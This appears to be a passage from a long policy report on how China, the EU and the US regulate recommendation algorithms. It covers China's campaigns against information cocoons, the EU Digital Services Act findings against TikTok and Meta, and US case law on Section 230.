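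Those who see the rules as a tool of censorship emphasize who applies them. Laskai wrote of the 2017 campaign that Toutiao's sin was "giving readers what they want". Sheehan and Du observe that the registry includes no invitation for citizens to evaluate an algorithm's bias, and that it reinforces the Party's role as the "ultimate arbiter" of what counts as security and risk. In August 2021, the Central Propaganda Department and four other bodies issued a guideline, quoted in the legal commentary, that called for governing recommendation algorithms so that "erroneous content" would have no channels to spread through.

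The text supports both readings because they mostly concern different articles. A ban on charging loyal customers more has little to do with ideology, and the user's right to delete a tag would be worth having in any country. The CAC's explanation of the Provisions combines the two, listing discrimination, price-gouging and addiction as problems and "ideological security" among the things at stake.

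The Provisions are also more precise about some requirements than others. They specify deadlines, fines and where on a page mainstream content belongs, and users can check for themselves whether an app has an off switch. But the Provisions do not define "mainstream" or "positive energy", and they leave "harmful information" to separate rules on online content. Under Article 34, the four agencies that issued the Provisions also interpret them. An outside researcher could count how often a feed shows official media, but could not tell from the text what share would satisfy the law. Officials can also change their view of what is mainstream, so a feed that complied last month may fail this month even if neither its code nor the Provisions have changed.

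The two readings conflict over a reader like Laskai's friend, who does not want official news. Article 11 mentions "autonomous user choice" alongside manual intervention, and Article 17 lets users delete the tags that personalise their feeds. Neither article gives users a right to remove mainstream content from the front page.

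## What has enforcement in China changed?

Chinese regulators have enforced the 2022 Provisions largely through campaigns, in which companies check their own products against a list of faults and officials then review the results. DigiChina translated the April 2022 order for one such campaign as *Notice on Conducting the ‘Clear 2022 Comprehensive Governance of Algorithms’ Special Action* (2022). The campaign that dealt most directly with information cocoons ran from 24 November 2024 to 14 February 2025.

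### The 2024–2025 campaign

The CAC ran the campaign with the industry ministry, the police ministry and the market regulator. According to TechNode's *Chinese authorities issue notice to regulate online platform algorithms* (2024), the campaign's targets included repetitive recommendations that create information cocoons, manipulation of trending lists, harm to delivery workers and higher prices for loyal customers. Companies had until the end of December to inspect themselves. Lim (2024) reported in *Beijing's internet censors have a new target* that officials would evaluate the results in January and could demand further changes by 14 February.

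The agencies also issued a checklist, which Cai explains in *“清朗行动”视角下的算法合规路径与实务参考*, a guide from a Chinese law firm. Platforms may not force users to choose interest tags. They must let users see and manage their tags, and must show less of a type of content after a user presses "not interested". When users turn personalisation off, the platform must keep the app working normally and not show frequent pop-ups asking them to turn it back on. The requirement to keep the app working fills the gap in the Provisions that Xiong had noticed on Zhihu.

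To prevent cocoons, platforms must remove duplicates and use dispersion, a rule that spaces out or limits similar items in a feed. The Provisions had only encouraged these techniques. But Cai mentions no minimum level of variety, and the effect of a dispersion rule depends on how the platform labels its content. Suppose a rule allows at most two videos on the same topic in any five in a row. Football can fill no more than four of the next ten places if the system treats it as one topic, but eight if match highlights and transfer news count as separate topics. An inspector who checked only whether the platform had a dispersion rule would pass both versions.

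### Douyin explains its algorithm

Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, disputed the premise of the campaign. On 8 January 2025 its vice president Li Liang denied that its algorithms help to create cocoons, TechNode reported. That month the company nevertheless promised ten measures to increase transparency, and on 30 March it opened a website describing how its recommender works.

The site describes two models. Two-tower retrieval turns the user's characteristics and each video's characteristics into lists of numbers. The closer a video's list is to the user's, the more likely Douyin is to recommend the video. Wide&Deep has one part that memorises which features have occurred together and another that generalises to combinations that have rarely or never occurred.

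This description is more informative than the one-page entries in the public algorithm register, and it helps explain how a feed could narrow. If a user's fingerprint reflects what they have watched, the system will tend to find similar videos, and watching those will keep the fingerprint much the same. Later steps in the ranking could counteract this, so the description does not disprove Li's claim. It also names the models without revealing what Douyin wants from them, which depends largely on the ranking weights.

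In August 2025 the internet regulator in Beijing ordered platforms under its supervision to publish the basic rationale, objectives and mechanisms of their algorithms, according to MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator in Beijing tells platforms to disclose algorithm rules* (2025). The Provisions had required much the same since March 2022, so officials were presumably dissatisfied with what companies had published. The Internet Society of China, an industry body, then issued a standard for managing recommendation algorithms, *互联网平台企业推荐算法管理规范* (2025), which took effect on 24 December.

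### Buttons for breaking the cocoon

The most visible change in the apps was a set of new controls. Douyin added a tool that shows users what they have recently watched and lets them adjust their preferences. Xiaohongshu, a social shopping app, introduced a similar tool with an "Explore More" button (Dou, 2025, *Douyin, Xiaohongshu, Other Platforms Tweak Algorithms as China Cracks Down*). Weibo, WeChat, Kuaishou and Bilibili also changed some features.

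The CAC announced these changes on 22 May 2025, three months after the campaign ended. In the same announcement, an official acknowledged that some features worked poorly, recommended content was often low quality, and feeds still fell short of public expectations. This admission is more credible than the announcement's praise because the regulator had a strong incentive to present its own campaign as a success.

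Sixteen months later, two researchers at a Chinese institute for popularising science were still making similar complaints. In *“破茧”功能，何以真正破除“信息茧房”*, a commentary for the newspaper *Guangming Daily*, Wang and Zhang (2026) say that platforms usually bury the controls deep in their settings menus and hardly ever promote them, and that the controls are used very little. They say that even when someone uses one, the feed soon narrows again unless the user responds strongly to the new material. They call this a "one-day trip outside the cocoon". They give no data, but the urn model suggests why the feed might narrow again.

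Suppose a user has 1,000 recorded clicks, 900 of them on football, and each topic's share of the feed equals its share of past clicks. The user presses a button, sees 50 videos on other subjects and clicks on ten of them. The other subjects' share of the feed then rises from 10% to 10.9%. Clicking on all 50 would have raised it to only 14.3%. A tool that edits the stored preferences, as Douyin's is meant to, should have a more lasting effect than the button, unless the system rebuilds the old profile from new clicks.

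The companies' incentives may also limit what such tools achieve. According to an AI-generated summary of Guan, Sun and Bao (2025), in *Growing Challenges of Internet Platforms Spur Calls for Reform*, platforms were trying to make minority content more visible, but their business models may favour similar content.

Wang and Zhang propose independent tests of how easily users can find and use the controls, with published rankings of the platforms. They also want platforms to add measures of diversity and source authority to the ranking formula, and to give approved science accounts a higher starting weight. That would help the kind of content their institute exists to promote. It would also use a source's status as a proxy for its quality, which is the same weakness as boosting official news outlets.

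### When Douyin's personalisation failed

On the evening of 31 August 2026, many Douyin users began receiving videos that had nothing to do with their interests. People who normally watched anime or pet videos got health tips, AI-generated dramas and military videos, and joked that they had entered a channel for the middle-aged and elderly. The problem continued into the next day and seemed to affect only some accounts, according to City News Service's *Douyin Users Complain After Algorithm Appears to 'Forget' Their Tastes*. Pressing "not interested" made no difference for some users.

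After a sudden, widespread malfunction in Douyin's recommendation algorithm, a hashtag calling its recommendations bad topped Weibo's trending list and drew 550 million views, Li (2026) reported in *抖音推荐算法突然大面积错乱*. Another hashtag read, "Where is my information cocoon?" Some users said they often complained about repetitive recommendations but did not want to escape the cocoon like this. A customer service agent attributed the fault to "system optimisation" without explaining the term, and Douyin did not answer Li's questions about the cause.

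The reaction does not show that people like narrow feeds. Those who enjoyed the change had less reason to post about it, and users considered the new content poor as well as unfamiliar. Searches and private messages had also failed for some accounts, which would have annoyed people whatever the feed contained. But the episode reveals a problem for regulators who want to measure variety. For a person who usually watches pet videos, a feed of health tips and military films is a large departure from habit, so a test that counted only unfamiliar topics could have recorded the fault as an improvement. A useful test would also have to measure whether users valued what they saw.

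### Penalties over trending lists

In September 2025 the CAC penalised five platforms over their trending lists. It acted against Xiaohongshu on 11 September, Weibo and Kuaishou on 20 September, and Toutiao and Alibaba's UC Browser on 23 September, according to Caixin's *China’s Online Content Crackdown Hits ByteDance and Alibaba Units* (2025). The regulator objected to celebrity gossip on the first three. An AI-generated summary of the Caixin article says that UC Browser had featured clusters of topics about extreme negative incidents from sources without official authority. Companies promised to set up teams to correct the problems.

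Trending lists are easier to police than personalised feeds. An official can open the list and see which topics a platform is promoting to a large audience, whereas a recommender may show every user something different. The 2024 checklist also requires companies to keep logs of each list, including the time, the rankings and the data used to calculate popularity. Inspectors could use these logs to check whether someone had interfered with a ranking. But the September penalties were reportedly for the subjects on the lists, so a platform could satisfy those objections by removing celebrity stories without changing its popularity formula.

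A year later, the Communist Party's propaganda department in Zhejiang province complained that some large platforms were still manipulating traffic for profit. Lianhe Zaobao's *浙江省委宣传部批平台滥用"流量权力"影响舆论* summarises the department's article of 8 October 2026, which describes paid places on trending lists and an organised trade in designing and promoting topics. The department also accused platforms of restricting ordinary accounts while tolerating bad content from popular ones, and of letting trivial entertainment crowd out posts about fairness and people's livelihoods. It called for platforms to publish their core rules and for outside bodies to assess them. A propaganda department has its own interest in controlling what the public sees, but the complaint shows that even officials did not think the earlier penalties had solved the problem.

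Regulators have also used recommendation rules to protect companies from criticism. In June 2026, major platforms signed a pact, drawn up under the CAC's guidance, that forbids them to recommend accounts specialising in negative information about businesses and entrepreneurs. According to United Daily News's *大陸發布網路平台新公約 不得推薦「AI生成企業負面內容」*, the rule depends on what an account covers, and a separate measure deals with false information. An account that accurately reported defective products could therefore lose its recommendations. The ranking would then serve the CAC's aim of a better online environment for business, but readers who wanted the warnings would be less likely to see them.

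### Delivery, ride-hailing and prices

Regulators obtained more specific changes from services that assign work and set prices. In January 2026 the Party's cyberspace commission issued a trial "negative list" of banned algorithmic practices. It covers food delivery, ride-hailing, freight, online shopping, travel and ticketing, according to Xinhua's *China pledges to step up algorithm governance on lifestyle service platforms*. On 8 May the CAC reported that 14 platforms had carried out 63 measures, made 139 commitments to follow the rules and accepted deadlines for another 125 items. If these counts do not overlap, the platforms had carried out fewer than one in five of the 327 items.

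The table gives some of the changes reported in May, mostly from etnet's *網信辦：美團、淘寶等平台積極響應算法優化*. The information about Ctrip, a travel agency, comes from etnet's *美團、攜程等平台承諾持續優化算法機制並保持透明度*.

| Area | Change in the product |
|---|---|
| Assigning orders | Riders for Meituan, Taobao's instant-delivery service and JD.com can refuse or pass on at least four orders a day without conditions |
| Delivery estimates | The same three services show customers a range of times |
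| Late deliveries | Meituan and Taobao ended fines; JD.com was gradually reducing them |
| Ride-hailing fees | Didi lowered its maximum commission from 29% to 27% and refunds the part of a driver's monthly average above 25% |
| Hotel prices | Ctrip withdrew an AI assistant that adjusted hotels' prices |

The negative list was only one cause of these changes. Meituan had begun replacing fines with points in Quanzhou in December 2024, during the earlier campaign, and announced in August 2025 that it would end fines everywhere by the end of the year. *抽成降了、超时免罚了、判责有人管了* (Lu and Chen, 2026) describes what replaced the fines. Meituan riders who are late too often must take training or temporarily stop receiving orders. Taobao's freelance riders start with 70 points, gain points for good deliveries, lose up to two for each late one and earn an extra reward above 75. A rider with 76 points can therefore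 lose the reward through a single late delivery. Riders are still under pressure to hurry, but less than when they were fined.

Another change directly addresses the loop in which riders' haste shortens later deadlines. In September 2026 a Party official said that some places had begun to pause the delivery clock while a rider waits at a red light (Shen, 2026, *中央社会工作部：开展平台算法综合治理*). A rider who runs the light then gains no time against the deadline. Riders can still shorten their recorded journeys by speeding between lights, and those paid by the order can still earn more by going faster.

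Pledges on pricing are harder to check. Platforms promised not to charge people different prices for the same product under the same conditions because of their browsing history, spending or willingness to pay. Cai points out that companies vary discounts more often than list prices. Two shoppers may see the same price but receive different coupons, and some differences, such as random prizes or offers for new customers, can be legitimate. The travel site Qunar went beyond list prices and promised to distribute coupons uniformly under the same conditions, but customers would need to compare offers with others to check whether it did.

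The CAC complained that some companies corrected their algorithms selectively or refused to change until others did. A delivery app that gives riders more time before its rivals do may quote longer waits and lose customers, even if every company would accept the longer time as a common rule. Regulators can solve this by making competitors change together. Officials expanded a related programme for workers, which covered eight platforms in 2025 and 25 in 2026, including some local ones.

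The official trade union federation took a similar approach by negotiating across whole industries. Lu and Chen report that by 10 November 2026, 18 companies in freight, ride-hailing, food delivery and parcel delivery had signed agreements on work rules and algorithms, covering more than 25 million workers. The freight platform Huolala promised to cut its overall commission to about 9%, and the ride-hailing company T3 wrote the local minimum hourly wage into its agreement. Companies also agreed to give people a larger role in deciding who is at fault. Yan Tian, a law professor at Peking University, considers the focus on algorithms the most important innovation, because platforms have to disclose and explain their rules before workers can bargain over them.

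These changes are more definite than those to content feeds, partly because they are easier to specify. A driver can see the commission on a bill, and a delivery rider knows whether the app deducted money for a late order, but someone scrolling through a feed can't tell whether it has become 10% more varied.

### New drafts and old complaints

In July 2026 the CAC asked for a second round of public comments on a draft revision of China's general rules for internet services, *互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）* (2026). Article 26 would prohibit anyone from disrupting the order of online services by posting, deleting, blocking, demoting or algorithmically recommending information. It would also ban fake clicks and manipulation of trending lists, and require providers to watch for such conduct with automated monitoring and human review. The article does not define when a recommendation becomes disruptive,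 though it cannot be meant to outlaw all recommendation. It targets people who abuse a ranking, so it would do little about a feed that narrows through the recommender's ordinary learning.

On 20 July the regulator also announced a campaign against "toxic cartoons", which hide violent or sexual material in altered versions of familiar children's shows, and against the algorithms that spread them. In the opinion piece *别让算法成为算计孩子的无形凶器*, Luo Jianglong (2026) welcomed the focus on recommendation and argued that earlier efforts had mainly deleted posts and closed accounts after the damage was done. The Provisions had banned harmful recommendations to minors four years before the campaign.

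In December 2026, the head of the CAC, Zhuang Rongwen, reviewed the regulator's work in the Party journal *Qiushi* (Zhuang 2026, *以网络生态治理更好服务国家造福人民*). He counted the "one-click cocoon-breaking" feature among its achievements. But he also listed information cocoons, induced addiction and algorithmic bias as problems that accompany the spread of algorithms, and wrote that some platforms still put traffic before responsibility. He called for better management of algorithms and said that the revision of the internet services rules was still to come.

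### The missing measurements

No known independent study compares Chinese feeds before and after the 2024–2025 campaign. Zhuang reports that more than 60 campaigns between 2021 and 2025 removed 828 million illegal or harmful items and dealt with 170 million accounts. These figures measure the amount of enforcement, not whether a typical feed became more varied or users spent less time on content they later regretted. *PersonaAct* found that simulated users' feeds on Bilibili narrowed, but it has no matching test from before the campaign, so it cannot show whether feeds changed.

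*How Different Information Nudges Influence Users to Disable Douyin’s Personalized Recommendation Algorithm* (Gao, Lyu and Meng, 2025) is a trial with 1,200 Douyin users, planned by researchers at Peking University. One group would read that turning personalisation off helps limit overuse, and another that it helps people find more varied information. A week later, each group would read the other message. A control group would read unrelated text. Participants would upload screenshots of their settings, and the researchers would record how long they used the app and ask about their well-being and opinions. The registry entry, last updated in May 2025, contains no results. The trial would show whether information persuades people to turn personalisation off, but not whether the campaign improved the feeds of those who leave it on.

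In its announcements of May 2025 and May 2026, the CAC named new features and gave counts of measures, but did not report how much any feed had changed. Some of the missing figures may already exist, because the 2024 checklist requires platforms to summarise the results of their measures against information cocoons and addiction, and to cooperate with inspections.

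## How does the European Union police recommender systems?

The European Union's main law on online platforms, the Digital Services Act of 2022, requires the largest platforms to work out how their own designs could harm people and to reduce those risks. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can challenge a company's assessment or its remedies. The EU has no equivalent of China's "mainstream value orientations", and the act does not list content that a feed must promote.

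Lawmakers still had to decide which harms count. The Act does not define "systemic risk", as Isola (2026) explains in *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA*, but Article 34 lists four kinds:

- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights
- threats to democratic processes and public security
- harm to public health, minors, or users' physical and mental well-being

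Trivial content is not on the list of harms, so the Commission would have to connect celebrity gossip to one of these harms before penalising a platform for it. Chinese regulators penalised platforms for having such gossip on their trending lists.

### The main duties

| Article | Who must comply | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | Online platforms, except small firms | Explain the main parameters of the recommender in the terms and conditions, and any options for changing them |
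| 28 | The same platforms, if minors can use them | Ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for minors, and show them no advertising based on profiling |
| 34 | Very large platforms | Assess systemic risks at least once a year, and before launching features likely to have a critical effect on them |
| 35 | Very large platforms | Take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks |
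| 38 | Very large platforms | Offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling |

A platform counts as very large if it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. TikTok, Facebook, Instagram and X all do.

An operator can comply with Article 27 without publishing its ranking weights. As with China's algorithm filings, its description of its recommender system could stay accurate even if the feed grew steadily narrower.

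Article 38 lets users avoid profiling, but few do. EU officials say 0.2% of TikTok users choose the non-profiled feed, according to *ԵՄ-ն մեղադրում է TikTok-ին «ճագարի անցքեր» ստեղծող ալգորիթմ մշակելու մեջ* (2026), a report on the Armenian news site mitk.am. Perhaps nearly everyone prefers the personalised feed, or perhaps many people don't know about the alternative or find it dull. Article 38 sets no standard for what the alternative feed should contain, so a platform could leave it as bare as the one Xiong found on Zhihu.

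Article 28 of the Digital Services Act sets only a general standard for protecting minors. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 are more specific but not binding. They advise platforms to prioritise what minors explicitly tell the service over what it infers from their behaviour.

Articles 34 and 35 matter most for drift. They require a company to consider how its recommender influences each risk, including foreseeable harm as well as harm that has already happened. The Commission therefore has to show that the company assessed the risk badly or did too little about it, not that a feed made anyone ill, which would be hard to prove given the research on well-being. The Act also provides for independent audits and researchers' access to data.

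The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. According to Computer Weekly, TikTok's owner, ByteDance, hoped for revenue of $186 billion in 2025, which would put the maximum fine at about $11 billion. The fines in China's Provisions are far smaller.

### Three findings against TikTok

The Commission began investigating TikTok under the Act in February 2024, and in 2026 it issued three preliminary findings about the app's design and its protection of minors. A preliminary finding is a formal accusation, and the company can examine the Commission's file and reply. The Commission also consults the European Board for Digital Services, a body of national regulators. The Commission may then adopt a non-compliance decision, which can include a fine, or close the case if the company makes binding commitments. By early December 2026, it had not reached a final decision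 on any of the three findings.

The finding of 6 February concerned addictive design. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (European Commission, 2026) names four features: autoplay, push notifications, a highly personalised recommender, and infinite scroll, which keeps loading new videos. According to Computer Weekly, the Commission believes such features put users into "autopilot mode" and may lead to compulsive use. Such use resembles the behaviour of the user's impulsive side in Kleinberg and colleagues' model.

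The Commission considered TikTok's existing screen-time tools too easy to dismiss and thought its existing parental controls demanded too much time and skill from parents, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *European Commission says TikTok's addictive design breaches DSA*. The Commission suggested that TikTok disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommender. An EU official told the Irish broadcaster RTÉ that companies must consider the best scientific evidence, and that several of TikTok's risk reports had serious shortcomings.

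In July the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok was failing to protect minors adequately, and wanted it to protect teenagers' accounts more strictly (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *EU-Kommission hält TikTok-Feed für schädlich*).

The finding of 6 November concerns the recommender itself. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the more a user interacts with a type of content, the more of it the feed recommends, which can be harmful when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission is in effect treating the feedback loop of the urn model as a possible breach of the law. One official told reporters that the Commission had never before directly addressed a recommender model based on engagement.

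The Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny* describes the two alleged breaches. The first is that TikTok did not adequately assess how signals such as watching and liking could draw people into rabbit holes. The second is that its safeguards are ineffective. Its measures to diversify the feed allegedly leave too much repetition, and its "not interested" button may change little because the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to users' explicit choices.

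Viewing time can outweigh a press of the "not interested" button. Suppose a feed adds one point to a topic for every ten seconds of viewing and deducts five for each press. A user watches four dieting videos for 30 seconds each and then presses the button. The topic gains 12 points and loses five, so the feed will show more dieting videos even though the user asked for fewer.

The Commission's suggested changes include relying more on explicit preferences, no longer using viewing time as a signal, making the controls easier to find and use, and regularly testing the algorithm. In the example, ignoring viewing time would leave dieting at minus five points. But likes would still count, and a person in distress may well like a sad video because it describes how they feel, so the change would weaken the loop but might not break it. The system would also have less information about the many people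 who never press a button, so their feeds might suit them less well.

The officials said they had focused on mental health rather than radicalisation because the evidence was strongest there. That is consistent with the research on YouTube.

TikTok rejected the findings in February as a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction" of its platform and promised to challenge them by every available means. In November it told Reuters that the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate" and misrepresented the platform's architecture, according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok's recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*. It also said that it gives users direct and intuitive control over what they see. The Commission's 0.2% figure and its criticism of the "not interested" button are relevant to that claim, but a control can be easy to use and still have little effect on the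 ranking.

### How TikTok rated its own risks

The Act relies heavily on companies' reports about themselves. TikTok's report for 2025 shows how hard these are for outsiders to check, as Isola (2026) argues in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*. In the report, TikTok accepts that recommendations may narrow what people see, and that repeated viewing can harm well-being even if every video complies with its rules. It calls this problem "Concentrated Content".

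TikTok rates this risk only as part of a category called "Online Engagement Risks", which also includes extended use, social comparison and dangerous challenges. The category has one set of ratings for minors and adults. TikTok rates its severity as medium-high, its probability as likely, and its overall risk as medium-high before safeguards and medium after them.

A combined rating for several risks can hide a safeguard that fails. If a category contains four risks, each scoring 8 out of 10, and a company's measures halve three of them but leave the risk from rabbit holes at 8, the average falls to 5. TikTok may not calculate its ratings this way, but readers cannot tell from a combined rating how much each risk has fallen.

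TikTok's main safeguard is to spread out videos on themes that could become harmful through repetition. The report does not disclose how much repetition the system allows, only that TikTok "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information". The company could therefore loosen the limit without making the published description inaccurate.

The evidence for the medium rating includes the number of videos TikTok removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion deals with videos that TikTok permits. Suppose 40 of the 100 videos in a user's feed are about sadness, and two of those break the rules. If TikTok replaces those two with videos about cooking, 38 of the 100 are still about sadness. Isola adds that TikTok measures its user tools by how many people adopt them, which does not show whether the tools change anyone's feed. She would judge the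 safeguards by whether they lead to fewer and shorter runs of recommendations that harm users through repetition.

ECNL (2026), a non-profit legal centre, found a similar gap in TikTok's treatment of fundamental rights. The company again rated the remaining risk as medium without giving substantive information about how it chose that rating. The Act lets companies withhold confidential information from the published reports, so the Commission may have seen evidence that the public has not. The Commission still found, in its preliminary view, that TikTok's assessment of rabbit holes was inadequate.

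Companies may also know more than they report. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Measuring Risk* compares the EU risk reports of Meta and TikTok with evidence from American litigation. Internal documents show that both companies studied how recommenders and notifications prolong use and create risks for minors, but their EU reports concentrate on harmful content and give little evidence about design. Meta accurately predicted that 99% of teenagers would not use an optional feature reminding them to take a break. If users and non-users were equally at risk, a feature that halved the risk for the 1% who used it would reduce the total risk to teenagers by about 0.5%.

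Public authorities have not always examined these reports critically either. The European Board must publish an annual overview of the main systemic risks and the measures against them. The first overview described the platforms' measures as effective despite the scale of the risks, according to Agence Europe's *Commission identifies massive risks on online platforms*. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) criticises the overview as largely a descriptive compilation of its source material. If that is right, its favourable conclusion adds little to the companies' own claims.

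### Meta and X

On 10 July 2026 the Commission made similar accusations against Facebook and Instagram. According to The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of risking mental health with addictive designs*, the Commission thinks Meta ignored available information about how long minors use the services at night, and failed to consider how optimising formats such as Reels, its short videos, could lead to excessive use. The Commission suggested switching off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and having the recommenders focus less on engagement. This finding is also preliminary, although the headline of Moon's *EU says Facebook and Instagram's 'addictive' design is illegal* (2026) makes it sound settled.

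Meta's 2025 risk reports do not treat mental well-being as a separate risk. Meta says harm to health can arise in every area, so it includes that harm when scoring the severity of each one. This is a reasonable way to avoid double counting, but Isola's comparison of the reports found no dedicated analysis of how engagement-driven features affect well-being, and no concrete measures against compulsive use. With its broad category, TikTok at least acknowledges that feed design can cause harm.

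The Commission has been investigating X's recommender for longer, with fewer results. It opened proceedings against the company in December 2023. In January 2025 it demanded internal documents about the recommender and ordered X to preserve records of any changes to it until the end of that year. Such records could help distinguish an owner's intervention from ordinary tuning or a surge of public interest. In January 2026 the Commission extended the inquiry to X's planned switch to a recommender based on Grok, the AI model behind its chatbot. The officials said in November that they were directly addressing an engagement-based recommender for the first time, which implies that they had not yet issued a finding on X's ranking.

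The Commission has taken a final decision against X on other matters, fining it €120 million in December 2025 for breaching transparency rules. Computer Weekly describes this as the first fine under the Act. In July 2026 the Commission approved X's plan for complying with the Act, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026).

| Case | Latest known step by early December 2026 | Final decision |
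|---|---|---|
| TikTok, addictive design | Preliminary finding, 6 February 2026 | No |
| TikTok, protection of minors | Preliminary finding, July 2026 | No |
| TikTok, rabbit holes | Preliminary finding, 6 November 2026 | No |
| Facebook and Instagram, addictive design | Preliminary finding, 10 July 2026 | No |
| X, recommender system | Investigation extended, January 2026 | No |
| X, transparency | Fine of €120 million, December 2025 | Yes |

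### Objections to the Act

The law firm Slaughter and May argues that the rules are too vague for companies to know with reasonable certainty how to comply. The Act refers to addictive design only in its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, which have no legal force of their own. *TikTok under the DSA* (2026), a commentary published by the University of Luxembourg, argues instead that the Act clearly covers scrutiny of TikTok's design, because very large platforms must identify and mitigate risks linked to the design of their services as well as remove illegal content.

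The objection is weak against the duty to assess risks, because Article 34 names both recommender systems and mental well-being, and TikTok's own report describes the danger of repeated exposure. It is stronger against the duty to mitigate those risks, because platforms have no official limit on how many videos about body image they can show someone in an hour. The Commission could set one, but companies might then meet it by changing how they label topics, as they could under China's dispersion rules.

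American critics see the Act as a threat to free speech. A few days before the February finding, the US House Judiciary Committee published a report accusing the Commission of having "pressured major social media platforms to change their global content moderation rules". Defenders of the Act usually reply that the Commission regulates design, not opinions. Alexandra Geese, a German member of the European Parliament, told Computer Weekly that recommenders themselves manipulate users' free choice, and that platforms, not users, want disinformation and hate.

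That reply works better for some remedies than for others. A feed that ignores viewing time or has no autoplay treats every subject alike. But a platform that limits repetition of harmful themes must first decide which lawful videos belong to those themes. It could reduce the reach of people describing their recovery from an eating disorder as well as people promoting extreme diets. Article 34 also covers risks to democratic processes, so the Commission could apply the same reasoning to political content, where the problem would be more serious.

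Changes in Europe may not change what Americans see. Tama Leaver, a professor of internet studies, said in Stokel-Walker's *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (2026) that the American version of TikTok already looks like an almost completely separate product since it changed owners. Isola, also interviewed for the article, was less sure that the European app would diverge from the others, because American states are also suing TikTok over addictive design.

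Other critics think the Commission is too slow. By early December 2026 it had issued preliminary findings of a breach in 20 cases but had fined only three companies, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*, a German news report. They were X and the online retailers Temu (€200 million) and AliExpress (€550 million). Proceedings under the Act have no fixed deadlines, and the TikTok investigation had lasted almost three years. A company can change its feed at any time, so a final decision may describe a system that has since changed.

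Vergnolle (2026) makes a stronger version of this criticism in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*. Users of X had Grok alter photographs of real people, and the results included at least 23,000 sexual abuse images of children. She asks what anyone can expect when the harm is more contested if the Commission cannot enforce the Act effectively in this case. Harm from recommender systems is more contested, because many people would defend a feed that gives viewers more of what they watch.

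The Commission replies that it needs careful proof because its decisions must survive in court, and that it wants better services rather than fines for their own sake. It can point to cases it closed after companies made concessions. TikTok settled a case about advertising transparency in December 2025, and the Commission ended a case against Meta at the end of November 2026 after the company promised to make illegal content easier to report.

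Investigations can also influence a company before they end. TikTok's 2023 risk report listed ten systemic risks, none of them about excessive use. In 2024, after the Commission opened its investigation, TikTok added a category covering online well-being and cited measures such as a default screen-time limit of 60 minutes a day for minors. The timing suggests the investigation prompted the change. But the Commission has since judged TikTok's screen-time tools ineffective, so early concessions may do little for users.

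### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a new consumer law, the Digital Fairness Act, which it announced in *Making your online experience fairer* (2026). The act would replace an existing directive on unfair commercial practices and add nearly twenty fairly specific obligations for digital services, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). It would apply to streaming services, game publishers and shops as well as very large platforms. The Digital Services Act would prevail if the two conflicted, as Legal 500's *The EU Draft Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains. The EU Kids Act, a separate proposal from September 2026 on age checks and the protection of minors, would also prevail over the Digital Fairness Act.

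Adults would gain the right to disable features that encourage excessive use, such as autoplay, unprompted notifications and "streaks", which reward people for returning every day (A&O Shearman, *Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). This right would be more precise than the general duty to reduce systemic risks, and users could check whether a company had complied. But the features could stay on until someone turned them off. If adults used the new controls as rarely as TikTok's users choose the non-profiled feed, only one in 500 would benefit. More people might switch off autoplay, because they would give up less than by leaving the profiled feed. The Commission's suggestion that Meta disable autoplay by default would also cover people who never open the settings.

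Proposed companion rules would give the Commission its first direct powers to investigate breaches of consumer law. National Law Review's *The Commission’s Consumer Package* reports that officials could inspect companies, require them to explain their algorithms and fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover. Officials could act only against larger companies, and only if a practice harmed or was likely to harm consumers in at least two-thirds of member states, together containing at least two-thirds of the EU's population. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, can both amend the proposals before they become law.

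## How do the United States and the United Kingdom frame the risk?

The United States has no general law like the EU's Digital Services Act. A 1996 law shields platforms from liability for other people's posts, and the First Amendment limits the government's power over speech. American states and injured users have therefore targeted narrower problems, such as ranking posts by a child's viewing history or careless app design. The United Kingdom's Online Safety Act instead lists kinds of content that platforms must keep away from children, including in their feeds.

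### Whose speech is a recommendation?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. The victim of a libellous post can sue its author, but usually not the platform. Courts disagree about whether a platform that recommends the post is still only passing on someone else's information.

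In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court in Philadelphia held that TikTok's recommendation of a video was the company's own expression, so Section 230 did not protect it from claims about the recommendation. Ten-year-old Nylah Anderson had died after attempting the "blackout challenge", in which people choke themselves until they faint, and her mother sued TikTok for recommending a video of the challenge to Nylah. The ruling let the case continue without deciding whether TikTok was to blame, and left open whether the result would be the same if a child found such a video by searching. Another appeals court had taken the opposite view of recommendations in *Force v. Facebook* (2019), so a platform's protection depends partly on where someone sues.

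The Philadelphia judges relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, which the Supreme Court had decided eight weeks earlier. It concerned laws in Florida and Texas that limited how large platforms could remove or demote posts. The majority reasoned that a platform expresses itself when it selects and orders other people's posts by its own standards, much as a newspaper editor does. But the Court made no final ruling on either law, and it did not address feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked in a separate opinion what should happen if an algorithm just shows each user whatever it predicts that person will like.

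*The Pipe, Not the Posts*, an alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes a trade-off between Section 230 and First Amendment protection. If a feed is the platform's own speech, the platform may lose the first but should gain the second. If the feed only carries users' speech, the reverse should hold. A platform would then always keep one of these defences, but a California ruling of August 2026 casts doubt on this.

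### A duty too vague to enforce

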